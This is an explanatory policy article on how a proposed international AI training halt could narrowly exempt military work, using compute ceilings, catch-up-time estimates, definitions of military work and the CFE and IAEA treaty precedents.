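# Narrowing a military exemption from an AI training halt: compute ceilings, time limits and confidential reporting

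## What a military exemption from an AI training halt is

An AI training halt is an agreement between states to stop training AI models above a stated size. It binds governments and the companies in their jurisdiction. A military exemption is a clause that frees defence or national-security work from some or all of the ban. No halt is in force, but researchers have published draft treaties for one, and in 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began discussing an AI slowdown in public statements.

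Armed forces have the money, secrecy and motive to train very large models, so a halt has to state what they may still do. Leakage is AI development that the parties meant to stop but that continues because of the exemption. Exempting all military work could allow so much leakage that the halt restrains only civilian laboratories, but the states that matter most may never sign a treaty with no military exemption.

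### Training, fine-tuning and deployment

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training is any computation that changes them. The computer adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Fine-tuning, which some drafts call post-training, is further training of an existing model, either on a smaller and more specific set of data or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computer strengthens the behavior that scored well. Deployment means running the finished model without changing its parameters, and this computation is called inference.

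Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting the arithmetic operations in it. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication.

Suppose an army wants a model that answers its mechanics' questions about spare parts. A contractor first trains a general language model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which here comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so one chip at full speed would need nearly two years and a thousand chips about 17 hours. The contractor then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of manuals and repair logs. That takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or a hundred minutes on one chip. Finally a mechanic asks about a gasket.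 Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a question and answer of a thousand tokens use 2 × 10^13 FLOP, a fiftieth of a second's work. (Real chips run well below their peak, so all these times are too short by a factor of two or so.)

In this example, the original training took ten thousand times as much compute as the fine-tuning, so a rule based on compute can restrict the training without restricting the fine-tuning. This gap is specific to the spare-parts model, and a developer can use as much compute as it likes for fine-tuning. Inference also adds up, and a billion such answers would take a third as much compute as the original training.

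### What a halt would prohibit

Two published drafts put the idea into legal form. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty modelled partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues that AI far smarter than humans would probably lead to human extinction. Both set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, about seventeen times the compute used to train the spare-parts model. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would reach it in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about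 four times that amount.

With the line that high, the army could build its spare-parts model from scratch without an exemption, although both drafts would put a run of that size under supervision. The same goes for much of what armed forces already use, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. A military exemption makes a difference only for runs above the line, which would produce the models the halt is meant to prevent: general-purpose models near or beyond the best commercial ones.

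The drafts treat existing models differently. Miotti's Article II would have each state prohibit the development of systems above the threshold and also their "deployment, transfer, possession and use". Read literally, it would oblige an armed force to give up any large model it runs today. Scher and colleagues, in the MIRI draft, want to preserve access to current applications and stop new, larger training. An exemption for deployment would therefore be a bigger concession under Miotti's text than under the MIRI draft, which would let armed forces continue most deployment anyway.

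Algorithmic progress also weakens a fixed compute threshold. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a run of 10^24 FLOP becomes more dangerous each year. Miotti therefore provides for a conference at least once a year to review the threshold, expecting that it will have to come down. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research into algorithms. An exemption clause has to account for the same progress, since an amount of compute that looks harmless for an army when the agreement is signed may not stay harmless.

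The unit of compute also needs a careful definition. Miotti defines a FLOP as a single-precision (32-bit) operation, but developers now do most of their training at 16-bit precision or lower. A defence ministry's lawyer could argue that, under that definition, a lower-precision run contains hardly any FLOP.

### A blanket exemption

AI law already contains blanket exclusions for defence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems sold or used in the Union, but Article 2(3) excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, whether a ministry or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", a system with both a military and a civilian purpose stays under the Act.

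The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened its own AI convention for signature in the same year. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. The exemption for national security is slightly narrower. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the state's democratic institutions.

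The drafters of both laws had little room to cover military AI, so the exclusions should not be read as findings that it is safe. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of the organisation's remit. States negotiating a halt from scratch would not have this constraint. A military exemption would also weaken a halt more than it weakens these laws. They deal mainly with how people build, sell and use AI systems in ordinary life, and they still largely work with the military excluded. A halt is supposed to keep certain models from existing, so it fails if a military trains them.

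The best argument for a blanket military exemption is that governments don't trust each other to stop training. A government that stops while a rival secretly continues may find out only when the rival's model is already inside its networks. Few states will accept that risk on the basis of a treaty, and few will let foreign inspectors into the programmes they would depend on in a war. A blanket exemption requires neither, and it avoids repeated disputes over which defence projects qualify. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports similar reasoning from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks.

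The drawback of a military exemption is that a state could continue its largest training runs by moving them into the defence ministry or by hiring the same company under a defence contract.

### No exemption

Miotti's draft and the MIRI draft both reject a general military exemption. Miotti's bans "civilian or military" development above the compute threshold, and a separate paragraph prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence for either purpose, however little compute they take. The MIRI draft's article on training contains no general exemption for militaries.

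The main objection to any exemption is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever trains it. Scher and colleagues worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and becomes capable enough to disempower humanity permanently. They worry because a model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written line by line, and nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike those it trained on. A defence laboratory would use the same methods as a company and face the same uncertainty. Its guards and security clearances would help prevent theft of the model, but they would not help its operators predict what the model will do.

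The objection can also be stated as a dilemma about the threshold. Either runs just above the threshold are safe, in which case the parties have no reason to forbid them to civilians, or nobody, including the army, knows whether they are safe.

The case against a military exemption is very strong when the danger is loss of control and weaker when it is misuse. Miotti's preamble names both dangers. Someone who mainly fears that a terrorist group will get help with a biological weapon can reasonably prefer a model under military guard to one on the open market. Neighbouring states may not be reassured, since to them the army seems the most likely misuser.

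An exemption would also reduce trust between the parties. A state that sees its rival's closed-off exempt programme growing has a reason to expand its own. Article IX of Miotti's draft would commit states to negotiate an end to the AI arms race, and allowing military training under the same treaty would work against that commitment.

### A narrow exemption

The reply to the objection is that major military powers may not sign a treaty without an exemption. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Even a perfectly written treaty would therefore achieve little if either country refused to sign, and Scher and colleagues write that the strategic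 interests of both "must be accommodated".

It is a guess that governments would refuse a halt without a military exemption, but a reasonable one given how European lawmakers have handled defence and how Bessent talks about the American lead in AI. Even so, an exemption may not be the only way to win their agreement. Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China the first members of the council that governs their proposed agreement, and would let each use its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. They also admit that the agreement would cede the American lead and that verification could expose sensitive information. Both drawbacks would affect defence ministries first.

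A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that the major powers sign a halt without an exemption, *q* the chance that they sign one with it, and *L* the leakage, as a share of all the development the halt was supposed to stop. The exemption is then worth having if

*q* × (1 − *L*) > *p*.

To use invented numbers, if an exemption raised the chance of signature from 10% to 30%, the parties would do better to accept it than to hold out for the strict text, as long as it let through less than two thirds of the forbidden development. A blanket exemption, which lets through nearly all of it (*L* close to 1), almost never meets this condition. But the formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the amount of development, and people who accept the extinction argument reject that assumption. If one model of the wrong kind is enough to cause extinction,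 what matters is the chance that an exempt programme produces it, and an exemption that lets through 5% of the forbidden development could be as bad as no halt.

A narrow exemption is meant to reduce leakage without losing signatories. Four limits are available, and one clause can combine them.

- A ceiling would set a numerical maximum on military training compute, counted over declared compute, meaning the chips, sites or training runs that a state has reported under the agreement.
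- An exemption for deployment and fine-tuning only would let armed forces run and adapt models that already exist but not train new ones from scratch above the threshold.
- An end date, or sunset clause, would close the exemption on a fixed day unless the parties renewed it.
- Confidential reporting would oblige each state to tell an international body what its exempt programmes are doing, under rules that keep the details from rivals and the public.

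### Where politics stood in late 2026

Governments and companies made several commitments about AI in the second half of 2026. None of them is a halt.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, should that become necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Any narrow military exemption would need some of the same tools, because a limit on military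 training is only as effective as the means of checking it.

Within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles to acting on it as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and resistance from President Trump. Eleven days later, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). As US law, it would not bind any other state.

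On September 29 Trump instead signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

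Talks between the United States and China came closer to the military question. In late September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

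That understanding concerns deployment, not the training that a halt would ban, so an armed force could comply fully and still train models of any size. Its scope is also unclear. In remarks carried by AsiaOne, Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations, which is a narrower category. Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced AI chips.

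On December 6, Amodei made the most recent statement about a pause. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone and would back one only as part of a global move that included China. He wrote that the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try".

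## Estimating how much an exemption lets through

To compare an exemption with a stricter treaty, negotiators need to estimate how much AI development the exemption would let through. They can estimate how much training compute it lets a state use each year, and how long the exempt programme would need to match the best model that existed when the halt began. Both are easier to work out than the share of development that a full halt would have stopped but the exemption allows. That share cannot be measured directly, because nobody can observe development that never happened.

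Forbidden development can get through in four ways. A programme can become more capable without exceeding its compute ceiling by using better methods. A company can relabel civilian work as military by moving it under a defence contract. A state can train on chips or at sites it has not declared, and an exemption makes this easier by giving it a lawful reason to keep large clusters at restricted sites. A state can also use the exemption to collect data, test methods and build clusters for use after the exemption ends or the state leaves the agreement.

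### The catch-up time

A short formula covers growth inside the limit. Let *F* be the compute of the largest training run at signature, *C* the most compute that one exempt run may use, and *g* the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, meaning the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If *g* is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP one year after signature produces as good a model as 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have produced on the day itself. A year later the same run is worth 9 × 10^24. The exempt programme matches the old frontier after *T* years, when

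*C* × *g*^*T* = *F*, so that *T* = ln(*F*/*C*) / ln(*g*).

If *F* is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in line with outside estimates of the largest runs of 2025, and *C* is 10^24 FLOP, the programme has to make up a factor of 500. That takes about 5.7 years with *g* = 3 and about 2.7 years with *g* = 10.

Developers often keep the training compute of their largest models private, so any value of *F* for 2026 is a guess. *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the largest run grew in step with spending, it would have reached 1.5 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Spending is only a rough guide to the size of the largest run, since companies also spend on inference and experiments, and chips get cheaper. The uncertainty in *F* has a modest effect on *T*. Raising *F* to 2 × 10^27 adds 1.3 years if *g*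 is 3 and 0.6 years if *g* is 10. The extra time is not really good news, because the programme needs it only to match a more capable model.

Some of this growth would happen without any exemption. The MIRI draft lets civilians train up to 10^24 FLOP with approval and monitoring, so civilian laboratories would approach the old frontier on the same schedule unless the parties lowered the threshold or slowed research. An exemption with a higher ceiling gives the military a head start over them of

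ln(*C*/*C*₀) / ln(*g*) years,

where *C*₀ is the civilian limit. *F* has dropped out, so negotiators can work out the cost of a higher ceiling without knowing the size of the largest run. A military ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the civilian limit, brings the date forward by 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and by exactly one year if *g* is 10.

The formula assumes that methods keep improving at a steady rate and that the programme does one run at a time, starting each from scratch. A real halt could make either assumption false. It would close or shrink many of the laboratories that improve methods, and Scher and colleagues would also ban some of the research, which should lower *g*. AI could raise *g* by speeding up the research that continues. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could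 come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If the programme is allowed to start each run from the model the last one produced, 500 runs at the ceiling add up to one frontier run, and *T* shrinks to the time the chips need to complete them.

### How fast methods improve

The value *g* = 3 comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls it the canonical estimate. However, the 2024 paper's data stop in 2023 and concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. Other estimates from the period were similar, such as Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress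 (v2)*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. Capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated the slope from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the members of a family differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They also calculated that frontier models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. That yearly improvement is equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

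That result depends heavily on the slope. The LLaMA 2 models alone would give a *g* of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 models a *g* of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also estimated what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Frontier capability had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would still add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On the central figures, even a ceiling that everyone obeyed would remove slightly less than half of the growth.

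Later estimates that include post-training are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The pretraining estimates it collects range from 1.1 to 300, and its author admits that the best guess might change from day to day.

In a post, MIRI looked at which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level of capability with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels. MIRI forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. This is catch-up progress, or how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It's the most relevant measure for an exempt programme, which would be trying to do the same.

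Developers behind the frontier have an advantage because they can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The MIRI draft would keep existing AI applications available, so an army that could query frontier models from before the halt could keep distilling them.

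There is also evidence that a capped programme would progress more slowly than the frontier did. Many improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but might make it four times as efficient at 10^25. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), ten years of progress may have cut the compute needed for very small runs, of 10^16 FLOP, by a factor of only 20, whereas an earlier estimate implied 22,000. At larger scales, 72% of the gain (measured in logarithms) came from switching from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use.

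A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is not small in this sense. Epoch AI calculates that the same experiments imply a gain of 2.23 a year at 10^23 FLOP, although this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18. But if progress comes in rare jumps, *g* is only a long-run average. An exempt programme could make little headway for several years and then reach the frontier within months of one discovery.

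Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for larger models, and their experiment leaves out post-training. Collecting and filtering data takes little or no training, so a treaty that bans large training runs would hardly affect it.

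The table gives the catch-up time for a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly gain *g* | Basis | Years if *F* = 5 × 10^26 | Years if *F* = 2 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, including post-training | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 20 | MIRI, catch-up progress | 2.1 | 2.5 |

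For a halt signed now, 10 is a better working value than 3. It accounts for post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Assuming too low a value is also riskier than assuming too high a one. If drafters assume 3 and the true value is 10, a ceiling meant to hold for nearly six years fails three years early, whereas the opposite mistake only leads them to review the ceiling sooner than they needed to.

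### Why pretraining loss does not give *g*

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which it had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), who presented the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, an equivalent measure, as a yardstick for all developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

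Multiplying *g* by seven would be a mistake. Loss falls when a developer uses more compute or uses compute better, but *g* counts only better use, and a plot of loss against release date cannot separate the two. The break may also have a mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects one company's delayed gains, and the rate may not last.

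Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, so estimating *g* from loss would have shown almost no progress over that period.

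Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress comes from sources other than better pretraining, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, while the best open models gained 13.3. About half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) would therefore continue if pretraining stopped improving. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to closed laboratories, especially if a cap meant they could improve only by means other than pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic warned that limits on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning. A defence laboratory under the same limit would have the same incentive.

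### A state with 10,000 chips

Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, a stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents held by a state's armed forces would cost a little over $300 million, roughly the price of three or four fighter jets.

At 8-bit precision an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, twice its 16-bit rate. Assume 50% utilisation, which is fair for a well-run cluster. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. The stock can therefore perform

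10,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year.

A blanket exemption would allow all of it. At that rate the state could repeat a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 19 months with the methods available at signature. It would finish sooner if it improved its methods first. With *g* = 3, its best plan is to do that for six months and then train for eleven, reaching the old frontier 17 months after signature. With *g* = 10, the best plan takes a year. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would delay reaching the old frontier until 5.7 years after signature with *g* = 3, or 2.7 years with *g* = 10. The ceiling therefore gains the other parties a little over four years in the first case and about 20 months in the second.

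The same ceiling hardly limits how much the state can use its chips. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 28 hours, so the state could do about 300 a year. Many would be experiments, which researchers use to find better methods. A ceiling on single runs could therefore leave the state with ample means to raise its own *g*.

The size of the state's chip stock is a poor guide to how much compute relabelled work could use. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, enough to buy the state's 10,000 chips every three days. If a clause exempted anything done under a defence contract, the estimate would have to include all the compute that contractors could bring to that work.

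For undeclared work, inspectors would have to estimate how much chip time they cannot account for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would take the 10,000-chip state less than twelve days, or about 3% of its yearly capacity, so ruling one out would require a register that convincingly accounts for about 97% of the year's chip time.

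Compute accounting misses chips that inspectors do not know about. A thousand such chips could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough for thirty runs at the ceiling. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. The 10,000-chip state would need only two such sites.

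Preparation is the hardest route to quantify, and the most useful measure is the time it saves later. If exempt research doubles the efficiency of the state's training methods, the frontier run that would have taken 19 months takes less than ten once the limits end. Chips that the military uses to run finished models can shorten the run further, since most of them can also train models. The danger depends on whether the state can finish the run before the other parties notice and respond.

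### What is known about real military compute

Neither the United States nor China appears to publish a total for the AI chips available to its armed forces. The most reliable public figures are for single government machines. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly equal to an H100 at 16-bit precision. Under the assumptions used for the 10,000-chip state, it could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, nearly three frontier runs of 5 × 10^26. That is an upper bound, because El Capitan was designed for physics and its users need it for that work. It belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, so an exemption for "armed forces" might not cover it, while one for "national security" would. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a scientific research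 machine with 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

American forces also rent computing power. Since 2022 the Pentagon has had a contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud services. Its value isn't enough to work out how many AI chips military customers use, or for how many hours.

Less is public about China. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, built the Tianhe supercomputers, which led the world rankings for several years in the 2010s. Chinese centres have since stopped entering their most powerful new machines in those rankings. Tender records show Chinese military institutes buying NVIDIA chips in small lots, but they don't show how many chips the armed forces own in total or how many they use in civilian data centres. The assumption of ten thousand chips, which is modest for the United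 States, is therefore a guess for China.

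## Defining which work counts as military

How much compute an exemption allows depends on how the clause defines military work, as the El Capitan example showed. Drafters can attach the exemption to an organisation, a purpose, a site or a named project.

A hypothetical case makes the options easier to compare. A company plans a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold in both draft treaties. The defence ministry will pay a third of the cost because it wants a model that can plan supply routes. The company will train the model in a commercial data centre and also sell it to shipping firms.

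### Organisation, purpose, site or project

If the exemption covers only the defence ministry, the halt forbids this run, because a company is doing the training. But each government decides what belongs to its defence ministry, so it could buy the laboratory or second the company's engineers to the ministry for a year. If the exemption also covers contractors, the government needn't do either. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI systems as those that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. That definition suits a paper about what arms control should cover, but in an exemption clause the word "use" would exempt nearly every leading model, because a single army subscription would be enough for a model to qualify.

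The EU's AI Act defines its military exclusion by purpose. Under such a test, the developer or the ministry declares what the model is for, and outsiders cannot check whether that is what they intend. General-purpose models add to the difficulty because the same training prepares them to plan supply routes, write code and answer customers' letters. The Act's word "exclusively" would disqualify the run in the example if the company mentioned the shipping firms. But if the company left them out and approached them a year later, the run would already have qualified.

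Under an exemption by site, the parties decide together what is exempt by agreeing on a list of data centres. Inspectors can check a building's location and power supply without knowing anyone's intentions. The run in the example is forbidden unless the commercial data centre is on the list, but if it is, every other customer in the building is exempt too. A state could also expand a listed site, and civilian developers could use it remotely.

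An exemption by project is the most precise. The parties approve a written description of each project, covering who trains the model, where, with how much compute and for which users. Its weakness is that a description can be too broad. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs, and a late phase of the plan would merge the remaining projects into it. Belfield does not suggest the partnership as an exemption, but if a clause exempted a project like it by name, the halt would have almost nothing left to stop in the countries taking part.

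### The Soviet naval infantry dispute

Deciding what counts by which organisation holds it has already caused a serious dispute in arms control. On November 19, 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which set ceilings on tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. They exchanged figures for their holdings the same day. The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items in the treaty's area that belonged to the naval infantry, the coastal defence forces, the Strategic Rocket Forces (which operate land-based nuclear missiles) and several civil-defence, training and internal-security organisations.

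Some of this equipment belonged to three divisions that the Soviet army had recently transferred to the navy. The transfer came before the treaty took effect, and the treaty did not cover naval forces, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Offer U.S. 'Half a Loaf' on European Arms Treaty*. In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected its figures but still left out almost 5,500 items. The other 21 signatories all rejected its reading of the treaty. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, the American negotiator James Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept this reading "over my dead body". The US government refused to send the treaty to the Senate for ratification, even after the Soviet Union offered in March to count half of the disputed weapons.

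The two governments settled the matter in Washington and Moscow that spring. The Soviet Union issued a legally binding statement in Vienna on June 14, 1991, that capped each force's equipment.

| Force | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Equal cuts elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Yes |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Yes |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | No |

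The navy kept its equipment, but the Soviet Union had to remove the same number of items from its other forces: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. These 3,738 items make up 69% of the 5,439 in the table. The cuts were less demanding than the totals suggest, because 753 of the vehicles could be exempted from the treaty's limits by removing the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks. The Rocket Forces' vehicles stayed outside the ceilings, but they had a separate cap and had to be armoured personnel carriers. American officials accepted this partly because they worried about who would guard Soviet nuclear material if the country became unstable.

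Neither side formally gave up its reading of the treaty, but the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) set a rule for the future. All land-based equipment in the limited categories would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the statement, the treaty or one associated declaration specified otherwise. A government could therefore no longer take a tank out of the count by changing who owned it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American legal commentary, describes this rule as "in many ways the most important provision".

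According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, the treaty also did not count equipment held by internal-security organisations, so an American general suggested to his Soviet counterpart that he move the disputed divisions to the Interior Ministry. The settlement did not adopt this idea.

Far more equipment escaped the treaty's ceilings through its geographical limit than through the naval transfer. Between July 1988 and November 1990, Soviet holdings of tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles west of the Urals fell from about 142,000 to about 64,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials explained that since 1989 the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. Moving the tanks broke no rule, because the ceilings were not yet in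 force and did not apply beyond the Urals. Under pressure, the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 items there by November 1995, but the promise was only politically binding. The Jamestown Foundation reported that in mid-1996, after the deadline, Russia was still agreeing to honour it.

An AI halt could borrow the rule from 1991. A clause might read: "All training runs above 10^24 FLOP in a party's territory or under its control, irrespective of who carries them out or pays for them, are subject to the halt unless Annex A lists them." A government then could not exempt a laboratory by moving it into the defence ministry. The parties should also agree on the annex before they ratify. The United States got its settlement while it could still withhold ratification, and it would have had less leverage a year later. The CFE treaty also let a party withdraw on 150 days'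 notice if another party built up weapons of the types the treaty limited, but outside its scope, on a threatening scale, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A halt could give a party the same right if it saw a rival's exempt programme growing.

The precedent is weaker for verification, because training runs are much easier to hide than tanks. Even though tanks are large and stand in the open, the suspected gap in the Soviet data was at first 20,000 to 40,000 items. American intelligence later put it at 2,000 to 3,000.

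### Submarine fuel

The nuclear treaties exempt some material based on its purpose. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their accounts of nuclear material and inspects their facilities. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, covers material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists). A submarine's reactor is military but not a weapon, so the treaty permits it. Paragraph 14 of the agreement sets out how the reactor's fuel can leave safeguards.

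The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity, confirm that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and pledge not to make nuclear explosives from it. The two sides then agree on timing, procedure and reporting. While the fuel is outside safeguards, the state keeps the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no role in approving the military activity and does not learn its secrets.

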